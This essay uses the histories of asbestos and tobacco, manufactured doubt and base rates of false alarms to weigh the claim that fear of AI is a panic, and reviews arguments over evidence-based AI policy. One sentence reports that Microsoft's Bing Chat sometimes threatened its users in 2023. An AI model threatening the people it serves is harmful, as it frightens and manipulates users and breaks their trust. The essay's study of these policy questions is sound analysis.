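# Tobacco and asbestos as precedents in the argument over whether fear of AI is a panic

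## What were the early warnings about tobacco and asbestos, and how were they resisted?

Tobacco and asbestos went on killing people long after the first warnings about them. People who warn of danger from artificial intelligence (AI) often hear that every new technology has caused a panic. Some of them reply that the warnings about cigarettes and asbestos were right and that governments acted decades late. Treating a real danger as harmless is usually called a false negative.

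British officials mostly ignored the early reports on asbestos, and nobody disputed them. By contrast, within four years of the first large studies of smoking, American cigarette makers set up an organisation to contest the evidence against their product.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that withstand heat and can be spun into cloth. Commercial mining began at Thetford, Canada, in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than 100 asbestos products. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that injured the lungs. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen jagged particles like broken glass. Women inspectors made similar observations in the annual reports for 1909 and 1910, which circulated widely among politicians. Gee and Greenberg write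 in *Asbestos* that these reports were "not refuted but simply ignored". Their chapter is part of a European Environment Agency report on the precautionary principle, the rule that serious suspected harm can justify action before the evidence is conclusive.

In 1899 the London physician Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old man who had worked in an asbestos factory for fourteen years. The man told him that ten people had been working in the carding room when he started there, and that he was the only one still alive. Murray described the case in 1906 to a government committee on compensation for industrial diseases. He added that, from what he heard, employers now took considerable trouble to keep the dust down, so the disease was less likely. The committee left asbestos off its list, and no one checked whether the other workers had died. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported some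 50 deaths among female asbestos textile workers, which had little effect either.

Regulators and insurers did act on some early warnings about asbestos. After experiments on rats in 1911, Britain's Factory Department pressed employers to install exhaust ventilation in the dustiest processes, but its inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to justify going further. Gee and Greenberg report that by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were declining to cover asbestos workers. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* dates the refusals slightly later, shortly after a medical journal described X-ray changes in 15 people with asbestos exposure.

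The death of Nellie Kershaw, a 33-year-old textile worker, in 1924 drew wider attention to asbestos disease, and further cases led the government to commission a study. Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, and Charles Price, a factory inspector, examined 363 asbestos workers and published their results in 1930. Gee and Greenberg report that 25% had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The rate was 66% among those with at least twenty years' service and zero among those with less than four. Newman Taylor's *The Asbestos Story* puts the rate in the longest-serving group at four-fifths. Both figures for that group are probably too low, because the study covered only people still at work and missed anyone who had left through illness.

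The world's first regulations to control asbestos dust followed in 1931, along with medical checks and compensation. They made some difference, and workers in one factory remarked that they could now see the clock on the wall. But the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out the people who installed and removed insulation, whose exposure was often worse. The authorities brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

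For the first thirty years, the record on asbestos mainly shows officials who did not follow up what their own inspectors told them, though later accounts often attribute the cigarette makers' methods to the asbestos industry in this period. Clear evidence that companies worked to keep findings from the public comes later and concerns cancer. Doctors in several countries reported lung cancer in asbestos workers during the 1930s, and Germany made it a compensable disease in 1943. By the end of the 1940s the industry held two unpublished American reports of excess respiratory cancers in mice.

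In the early 1950s Turner Brothers, which owned the Rochdale factory where Kershaw had worked, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study deaths among its workers. Doll followed 113 men who had spent at least twenty years in dusty areas. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* reports that 39 of them died, against 15.4 expected from national death rates, and that 11 died of lung cancer, against 0.8 expected. The group was small, but the probability of so many lung cancer deaths occurring by chance was about one in a billion. Turner's directors tried to suppress the findings, but Doll published them in 1955, reporting a lung cancer risk about ten times the normal one. The British government did not accept lung cancer from asbestos as grounds for compensation until thirty years later, and then only in people who also had asbestosis.

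In 1960, the pathologist Chris Wagner and colleagues published the histories of mesothelioma patients in South Africa's asbestos mining districts. Mesothelioma is a normally very rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Gee and Greenberg count 47 cases, all but two with known asbestos exposure; Newman Taylor counts 33, all but one with exposure. More than half of those 33 people had never worked with asbestos and had only lived near the mines. Some patients had played on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease.

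In the United States, the physician Irving Selikoff asked companies for their records. They refused, so he used trade union records instead. Of 392 insulation workers with at least twenty years' exposure to asbestos, 339 had asbestosis, and the lung cancer rate was seven times normal. A representative of the Asbestos Textile Institute called Selikoff a "disturbing sore thumb". By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

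Sweden banned blue asbestos in 1973 and nearly all asbestos by 1986, according to *The Tale of Asbestos in Sweden 1972–1986*. France banned every form in 1997. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998, a hundred years after Deane's report, and the European Union gave member states until 2005 to comply with its ban.

Suppression explains only part of this delay. Asbestos prevented fires and insulated boilers, and *The Lancet* argued in 1967 that it could save more lives than it endangered. Gee and Greenberg answer that the journal badly underestimated the deaths and offered little evidence that asbestos was irreplaceable. They point out that some American refineries had used mineral wool since the 1940s. They also cite a Dutch estimate, prepared for Greenpeace, that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of the country's roughly 52,600 victims.

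### How latency hid the harm

Latency, the time between exposure to a hazard and the appearance of harm, averages 20 to 25 years for lung cancer caused by asbestos and about 40 years for mesothelioma. A factory can therefore run for a generation before the deaths begin, and by then the evidence concerns conditions that no longer exist.

Suppose a factory cuts its dust levels in 1932. Nobody can measure the cancer risk at the new level until the 1950s. By then the managers have improved the ventilation again, and they can blame the deaths on the earlier conditions. Testing that claim takes another twenty years. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna", and the reassurance that past conditions were to blame recurs throughout their history of asbestos. Murray offered it in 1906. In 1955 Turner Brothers took comfort that the men in Doll's study had started work before the 1931 rules.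 In 1965 a follow-up of the Rochdale workers raised the possibility that the hazard had disappeared completely.

Healthy survivors also made the danger harder to see. Deane noted in 1898 that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive on it, and that only comparative death statistics could settle the matter. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union adviser, workers pointed him to the pensioners who came to the annual party. *Cause-specific mortality among workers in asbestos mining and enrichment factories*, a recent study of Russian miners and mill workers, shows how misleading this effect can be. Overall mortality was lower than in the surrounding region, even though the most heavily exposed men had significantly more lung cancer. The researchers attribute the low overall figure mostly to employers hiring particularly healthy people and to regular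 medical monitoring.

Because of the latency, deaths also continue for decades after a ban. Newman Taylor expected British mesothelioma deaths to peak at around 2,500 in 2020, some twenty years after the ban, and expected another 50,000 to 60,000 cases by 2050.

Smoking made the asbestos evidence harder to interpret because it made lung cancer common in the general population. Later research found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, smoking alone by ten, and the two together by more than fifty.

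### Tobacco

In 1939, the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper linking smoking to lung cancer, as *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts. Two case-control studies provided much stronger evidence in 1950. Such studies compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people without it.

In London, Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill compared 709 hospital patients who had lung cancer with 709 patients of the same sex and similar age who had other illnesses. Among the men, 2 of the 649 with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the 649 in the other group. In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham studied 605 men with lung cancer and found that 96.5% had been at least moderately heavy smokers for many years, compared with 73.7% of male hospital patients without cancer.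 Because most men smoked in 1950, the contrast is clearest in how few of the cancer patients had never smoked.

Studies of this kind depend on patients' memories and on a fair choice of comparison group, so critics could reasonably ask for more evidence. Doll and Hill provided it by following British doctors over time and reporting results in 1954 and 1956. Wynder and colleagues had shown in 1953 that painting cigarette tar on mice caused cancers. According to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), newspapers gave the mouse experiment enormous coverage because *Reader's Digest* had already alarmed the public with an article called "Cancer by the Carton".

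On 14 December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York, as Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* describes. They agreed on a joint response and agreed not to advertise their own cigarettes as less risky than a rival's. John Hill, the firm's head, persuaded them that funding science would serve them better than avoiding it.

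Three weeks later the companies ran a full-page advertisement, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954), in more than 400 newspapers. They stated that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, promised to fund independent research, and called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also appealed to past false alarms, writing that critics had blamed tobacco for practically every disease over 300 years and that "one by one these charges have been abandoned for lack of evidence".

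Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the judgment in a later federal case, found that scientists had not yet reached a consensus between 1953 and 1964, so it was still possible to doubt in good faith when the statement appeared. But the companies knew more than they admitted. They had already documented many carcinogens in cigarette smoke, according to trial findings quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's brief to the Supreme Court, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*. For more than forty years, they maintained that the question was open. This is manufactured doubt, a deliberate effort by an interested party to make evidence of harm look more uncertain than it is.

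In January 1964, after fourteen months of work for US Surgeon General Luther Terry, a ten-member committee settled the scientific question by concluding that smoking was "causally related to lung cancer in men" (Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, *Blowing Smoke*). Congress required warning labels from 1966 and ended broadcast advertising of cigarettes in 1971. The companies went on denying the link, though their executives were well informed by then. In a July 1963 memo, the general counsel of the manufacturer Brown & Williamson had assessed the damage that the coming report might do (PBS, *Addison Yeaman Memo*).

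The most famous document of the period also comes from Brown & Williamson, where someone wrote in 1969 that "Doubt is our product", because doubt was the best way to compete with the body of fact in the public's mind. According to SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* page, the writer was probably a brand marketing supervisor, and the document proposed editorial text for cigarette advertisements. One of its stated aims was to remove the "false conviction" that smoking causes disease. The line is therefore weaker evidence of what the industry's leaders privately believed than its fame suggests, though it describes their policy accurately. In 1964, just after the Surgeon General's report, a senior Philip Morris executive had written of the need to "give smokers a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". From the 1970s, according to a later European Environment Agency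 chapter, the industry applied the same methods to research on second-hand smoke.

Lawsuits eventually made the internal papers public. In the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement, the major companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and accepted limits on their marketing. The agreement also dissolved three of the industry's research and lobbying bodies, including the successor to the 1954 committee.

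The federal government sued separately in 1999. After a nine-month trial with testimony from more than 200 witnesses, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had run a racketeering enterprise. She wrote that over more than fifty years they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public", suppressed research and destroyed documents. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* notes that she found no proof of the government's allegation that the companies had deliberately kept less hazardous cigarettes off the market. On appeal, the companies told the D.C. Circuit that they were not challenging any of her findings, and the court upheld the fraud verdict in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009).

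The penalties were light because an earlier appeals ruling had barred the court from taking the companies' past profits. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, but they contested the wording. She was still settling the text nearly a decade after the verdict, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2016), where she complained that they were trying to stall once again.

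### Two books on manufactured doubt

Much of the current argument draws on two books. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that a small group of prominent American scientists, several of whom had built careers in Cold War weapons research, helped industries and free-market think tanks cast doubt on one finding after another, including those on smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. "Tobacco strategy" is the historians' name for the cigarette makers' method of promoting favourable research and calling for more study to delay regulation.

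David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later ran the US workplace safety agency, took the title of *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008) from the 1969 memo. The book is mainly about hired consultants who reanalyse data and dispute studies for manufacturers facing regulation or lawsuits. Unlike the other book, it documents asbestos at length, along with lead, benzene and other workplace hazards. Michaels traces the method to tobacco, but it may have begun about a decade earlier. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* presents evidence that sugar companies had developed many of the techniques by the 1940s.

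### How selective sharing misleads a rational policymaker

It is hard to prove that the tobacco strategy caused the delay. Smoking was common among doctors and legislators, and the companies gave generously to politicians, so reform might have been slow anyway. The philosophers of science Weatherall and colleagues therefore built a computer model to see what changed when they added or removed a propagandist.

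In the model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better. (For tobacco, the equivalent truth would be that smoking causes cancer.) In each round they run trials, share the results with their neighbours in a network, and update their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. Policymakers run no trials. They start out sceptical of the new treatment and update in the same way on results they receive from scientists and a propagandist. The propagandist passes on only the genuine results that happen to favour the wrong answer.

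Under many settings, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. This happened because honest studies of a modest effect sometimes point the wrong way, and small studies do so often. If a treatment works 60% of the time, about 17 in every 100 studies with ten patients will show it succeeding in fewer than half the patients. With a hundred patients per study, only about 2 in 100 will.

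A worked example shows how much damage selective sharing can do. Suppose a policymaker thinks a treatment is equally likely to work 60% or 40% of the time, and the true rate is 60%. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Twenty scientists each run a ten-patient study, and about three of the studies are misleading, with, say, four successes and six failures. A policymaker who read all twenty would typically see about 120 successes in 200 patients and put the odds at around ten million to one in favour of 60%. If the policymaker instead saw one typical study, with six successes, and the three misleading ones from a sponsor, the odds would be about five to one against 60%, even though the data are real and the arithmetic is correct.

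The policymakers in the model are rational only in a limited sense, since they never ask why a study has reached them. In the main version they may also count the same study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist's influence but didn't eliminate it. Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, when the true effect was larger and when each study was bigger. Adding scientists to the field often made things worse, because it gave the propagandist more stray results to choose from and didn't help policymakers who could follow only a few scientists.

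Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a sponsor who pays for research and publishes only the results that suit it. The sponsor does best by splitting the budget into the smallest possible studies. With money for 1,000 patients, a single large trial of the treatment that works 60% of the time would almost certainly show that it works. A thousand one-patient trials would produce about 400 failures, which the sponsor could publish while withholding the 600 or so successes.

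Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. When the researchers replaced the propagandist with a reporter who shared one result for each side in every round, the policymakers took longer to accept the truth. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to follow a roughly similar rule, the Fairness Doctrine. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used it to demand airtime for its own science.

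## How are the two cases used against the claim that fear of AI is a panic?

In 1954 the cigarette companies told newspaper readers that 300 years of charges against tobacco had come to nothing. People who reject warnings about AI often make the same kind of argument, that earlier alarms proved false. On 21 September 2026 President Donald Trump wrote that "the same people" who had predicted death from global warming were now predicting it from AI. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) quotes the post and corrects its claim that the planet was cooling. A week earlier Trump had called the idea that AI would take over the world a "HOAX". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with him by phone that there was excessive alarmism, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

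People who cite cases like tobacco in reply make three separate arguments: that some dismissed warnings proved right, that those who profit from a product have reason to deny its risks, and that demands for more evidence can be a delaying tactic.

### The panic claim

Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, told a panel at the DealBook Summit (2024) that people had once taken everything from trains to electricity for the end of the world. The AI researcher Yann LeCun shared a comparison with coffee, which kings and queens once feared because coffee houses bred revolution. LeCun also has a separate, technical reason for doubt, based on how language models work. In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he says there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them.

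A list of old fears proves little by itself, but the psychologist Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, explains why such fears keep returning. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and compared them to alcoholics. Researchers later asked nearly the same questions about comic books, television, video games and social media. According to Orben, evidence never settled any of these worries before people moved on to a newer technology.

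Orben divides the cycle into four stages:

1. People assume that a new technology affects everyone in the same way and that society can't steer it. They blame it for whatever social change already troubles them.
2. Politicians win attention by standing up to the industry, and ask scientists to find the answers.
3. The scientists have no shared theory to build on, so they begin again with the crudest question, such as whether the technology harms children in general.
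4. Useful answers come too late to guide policy, and a newer technology starts the cycle again.

*What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to think it corrupts the young. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* applies the idea to AI, suggesting that some current ethical concerns may fade as earlier worries about portable cameras did.

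The strongest version of the panic claim follows from this work. If people become frightened of new technologies whether or not they are harmful, then fear of AI is no evidence that AI is harmful. This is a good argument against treating public anxiety as proof of harm, but it doesn't show that AI is safe or weaken arguments for loss-of-control risk that rest on how AI systems behave. Orben's cases also concern children and media, so they are closer to current worries about chatbots and social media than to fears of human extinction.

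Orben also does not conclude that governments can safely wait. She calls the precautionary principle an extreme solution that could block useful technology, but she cites Collingridge's 1980 warning that by the time a technology's harms become apparent, control has become "very difficult, expensive and slow".

### Dismissed warnings that proved right

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered the coffee comparison on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2024. He agreed that many panics had proved unfounded, but said people had worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin until each had harmed a great many people. Asbestos would support his point equally well. Any one of these cases shows that a warning can resemble past panics and still be right.

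Alexander looked for a better argument behind the coffee comparison. People who use it may mean that most technologies turn out fine, but they argue the same way about overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. They may mean that the world has never ended, but the overpopulation and cooling forecasts were of many deaths, not everyone's, and forecasts of mass death have sometimes come true. The most plausible reading he found is that one example reminds people of many past panics. That would be evidence only if panics were shown to be more common than ignored warnings. Alexander thought that nobody had shown this and that it might be impossible to show.

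Alexander then admitted that his own side argues the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander had found this a useful warning against being too sure that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was impossible. On reflection, he saw that it had the same form as the coffee story. It refutes only the few people who claim to be completely certain.

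The admission also limits the use of tobacco as a precedent. Anyone who looks for dismissed warnings that proved right will find some, just as anyone who looks for panics will. Alexander compares this to hearing that Russia has good tanks from someone looking for reasons Russia will win a war. The listener learns almost nothing, because either side is bound to be ahead on something.

Under Bayes' rule, calling a warning a panic should change someone's mind only if people use that label at different rates for real dangers and false alarms. The new odds that the warning is right are the original odds multiplied by the share of real dangers that people call panics, divided by the share of false alarms that they call panics. For example, if 20 out of every 100 warnings concerned real dangers and the other 80 were false alarms, the original odds would be 1 to 4.

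| Real dangers that people call panics | False alarms that people call panics | Warnings with the label | Share of those that are real dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 18 real, 72 false | 20% |
| 45% | 90% | 9 real, 72 false | 11% |
| 90% | 45% | 18 real, 36 false | 33% |

In the top row, calling a warning a panic leaves the chance that the danger is real at 20%. If critics are good judges and dismiss real dangers half as often as false alarms, the label is a reason to worry less, although one in nine of the warnings they call a panic is still right. The label would be a reason to worry more if people dismissed real dangers twice as often as false alarms, as in the bottom row. This might happen because companies fight hardest where the evidence against them is strongest.

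The same calculation applies to the fear itself. If people raise the alarm about harmful and harmless technologies equally often, an alarm is not evidence either way. Orben's cycle gives a reason to think the two rates are closer than they seem. But alarm would be evidence of safety only if people feared harmless technologies more often than harmful ones, which Orben's account doesn't imply.

### Who profits from denying a risk

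The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* that AI researchers, executives and companies have a motive to dismiss its risks, because their income, funding and reputation depend on the unobstructed development of AI. They can expect regulation, extra costs or even a ban on some research if they admit a danger. Yampolskiy recalls that tobacco representatives assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and that oil companies denied the link between fossil fuels and climate change "despite knowing better". He thinks any ethics panel would flag the conflict of interest.

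Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a more recent version of this argument. He wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI was only a tool.

A financial interest is a good reason to check what someone says, but it isn't evidence that the statement is false, because a company has reason to deny false accusations as well as true ones. Judge Kessler relied on more than the cigarette makers' profits when she ruled against them. She had internal papers showing what they knew while they were denying it. Financial motive explains little of the early asbestos history, which was mostly official neglect.

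Yampolskiy calls AI sceptics "very smart, ethical human beings" and doesn't accuse them of dishonesty. He thinks anyone who says existing systems pose no risk is in denial. But he considers "skepticism" a fair word for doubts about the danger of future superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet.

Critics of AI warnings also argue from motive. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, suggests that people in the industry tell frightening stories about AI because the attention brings in investment. One reader of Astral Codex Ten thought the real point of the coffee comparison was that most threats "drummed up by people who stand to gain" from them never materialise. Clark's company sells AI, so a suspicious reader could discount his warning on the same grounds. Both sides have interests at stake, so who profits can't settle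 whether the danger is real.

### Demands for more evidence

Evidence-based AI policy is the position that far-reaching AI rules should wait for strong evidence of the risks they address. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the fullest case against it. The paper quotes several people who took the position in 2024, though they were not all asking for the same thing.

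Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks in question "should meet a high evidentiary standard". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risks (the dangers it adds to those of existing computer systems). The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to putting a probability on the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

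More research could satisfy Casado. The objection from Narayanan and Kapoor is harder to meet, since no one can collect a record of past extinctions. They argue only that governments should not act on speculative estimates of the risk, not that the risk is zero. Casper and colleagues also quote Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser who saw no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI systems. Researchers can test that claim now because it concerns present harm.

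Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the topic removed and invite readers to guess the source, to show how familiar such demands are. "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence" comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress on tobacco in 1965. In a 2024 letter about a Californian AI bill, members of Congress conceded that the risks might justify precaution, but wrote that "current evidence suggests otherwise". The remaining quotation is from a 1990 paper in which Fred Singer called the science behind climate action "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

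The strikingly similar wording does not show that the speakers had similar motives or were equally wrong. The doctor was testifying a year after the Surgeon General's report on smoking, so the evidence he was asking for already existed, whereas the members of Congress wrote about harms that nobody had yet observed. The choice of quotations also has the weakness that Alexander found in lists of examples, since people who were right to doubt an alarm must often have used much the same words. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against judging the other side from quotes taken out of context.

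More specifically, they complain that the article by Bommasani and co-authors did not disclose that five of the seventeen had ties to companies that AI rules might affect. A note added in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but not what they were. Readers were entitled to know about these ties, though the omission doesn't mean the authors argued insincerely. In their acknowledgements, Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussions.

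A demand for evidence is better judged by whether it specifies what would be enough. The cigarette companies kept the question open for over forty years, whatever the studies found. Bommasani and co-authors set four milestones, including a classification of AI risks and research on the marginal risk of each. Casper and colleagues find these easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have reached them. A database of AI risks arguably met the first milestone before the article proposing it appeared.

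Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about people who warn of catastrophe, objecting in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they offer "no standard argument to respond to". A reader replied that it was unfair to count only empirical evidence.

#### Why waiting can bias the evidence

Casper and colleagues' stronger argument is that, whatever anyone's motives, the available evidence on AI is lopsided, so a policymaker who waits for it will neglect some risks more than others. One reason is that companies do not always disclose failures. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. For example, developers can train a language model not to insult a group of people, while subtler prejudice remains in the associations it makes.

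A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth, and those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. This matters most for loss-of-control risk, where the first clear evidence might be the disaster itself. But a string of safe flights can also be followed by many more, so the example shows only that a clean record can't rule out catastrophe.

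Industry also has a large presence in AI research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the top twenty organisations by number of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which most of the academic computer scientists sampled had worked for large technology companies or taken money from them. This gives companies influence over which questions researchers ask, without any of the false statements that Kessler found in the tobacco case.

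#### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues conclude from this that ignorance is a reason to pass some rules quickly. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. They accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these cost little and generate the missing information.

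They list fifteen goals of this kind. Governments could require developers to register their most advanced systems, submit to outside risk assessments, document how they would shut a system down, and report serious incidents. Other goals include protecting whistleblowers and letting courts compare a company's safety documents with its competitors'. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen by February 2025, and the United States had adopted one, a government AI institute.

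The asbestos history supports this proposal better than the tobacco history does. A rule requiring factories to report deaths among their workers would have let officials check what Montague Murray told them in 1906. It could have exposed the danger long before the 1930 study without restricting production. Like the asbestos companies that refused to give Irving Selikoff their records, AI developers hold most of the information about how their products fail. They also have a reason not to write it down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw could later help a plaintiff.

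Opponents might answer that paperwork is a burden too, and that it leads to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of what is on the list. They add that if lawmakers later regulate further because of the information, evidence-based policy is working as it should. Their answer about the burden is less convincing for smaller companies, which have made no such promises, although rules that apply only above a certain level of spending or computing power would exempt most of them.

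The two camps are closer than the tobacco comparison suggests. Bommasani and co-authors ask for strong evidence only before highly committal policy. They also call for incident reporting and a registry, but give regulators no particular role. S. J. Green, who had helped run British American Tobacco's campaign of denial as its head of research, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". He overstated the point, because it was reasonable to ask for more evidence after the 1950 smoking studies.

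## How often have alarms about technology been unfounded?

Scott Alexander doubted that anyone had shown panics to be more common than ignored warnings. The nearest thing to a systematic count is *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which reviewed 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment and found that only four were truly false alarms. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), a chapter for the European Environment Agency, lists every case and its classification. The review suggests that critics often mistake real dangers for false alarms, but it doesn't measure what share of all alarms turn out to be false.

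### The 88-case review

For its first volume on early warnings, the agency asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. The researchers then searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. A handful of works, largely by critics of regulation, supplied most of the cases.

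A case counted as a regulatory false positive only if it met two conditions. First, a government must have acted against the suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and not merely ordered more research. Second, later evidence must have given at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist, which starts at 67% on the scale the researchers borrowed from climate science. They relied on international expert panels where they could, then on national agencies, and otherwise on journal articles.

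| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, which harmed mountain forests in the eastern United States |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power, where radioactive waste is a hazard as well as accidents |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
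| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, though most scientists now think it doesn't do so in people. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 after animal studies suggested harm, and approved no more irradiated foods until the 1980s. In 1971 the US agriculture department had farmers plant extra maize because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to devastate the harvest for a second year. The disease came back but did much less damage. The remaining case is the swine flu vaccination programme of 1976. Only saccharin and irradiation were alarms about a technology or product, since the other two were about natural diseases.

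### How far the count can be trusted

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had labelled highly uncertain risks as real, sometimes by treating a cautious upper estimate as the true value or a statistical association as a proven cause. Such criteria could classify a harmless substance as a "real risk", which might explain why the researchers found so few false positives. Some entries do look doubtful. The real risks include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they think the main result would hold.

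The tests also required government action before an alarm could count as false, but not before a danger could count as real. The ratio of real to false therefore depends heavily on how one counts the undecided and unregulated cases. This recount leaves out the 13 cases of trade-offs and narrow definitions.

| Treatment of the disputed cases | Real | False | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out undecided and unregulated cases | 28 | 4 | 88% |
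| Count unregulated alarms as false | 28 | 15 | 65% |
| Count unregulated alarms as false and split the undecided cases evenly | 44 | 31 | 59% |
| Count all undecided and unregulated cases as false | 28 | 47 | 37% |

The bottom row is too harsh because it counts unresolved and unregulated alarms as false. Not every unregulated alarm was false, and that group includes the alarm over asbestos in hair dryers. The top row is closest to the published conclusion, but it leaves out more than half of the cases.

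Even perfect sorting would not produce a base rate, the share of all past alarms that proved right, because critics compiled these lists from warnings they thought baseless. The lists leave out the warning about smoking because almost everyone came to accept it, and such omissions make alarms look less reliable than they are. They also leave out scares that faded before anybody wrote about them, which has the opposite effect. The review is better evidence about the critics. By its count, they were wrong about 28 of the 88 warnings, nearly a third, so a critic's calling something a false alarm is weak evidence that it is one.

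Allan Mazur of Syracuse University avoided part of this problem by starting from a list that had not been compiled to discredit warnings. It was Edward Lawless's earlier list of 31 public controversies about technology and health between 1948 and 1971. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 of the 31 warnings (58%) proved valid. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. Heavily publicised warnings were no more or less likely to be true than others.

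Mazur's sample is small and covers only alarms that became national controversies. The rule about sources also has important exceptions, including Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT as a writer, not a research scientist. Still, the source of a warning is a better guide than the level of public fear.

### Mobile phones and brain tumours

In 2011 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed the radiation from mobile phones as possibly carcinogenic, mainly because of two large case-control studies. Hansen and Tickner later called the evidence inconclusive, partly because few people had used a mobile phone for more than ten years.

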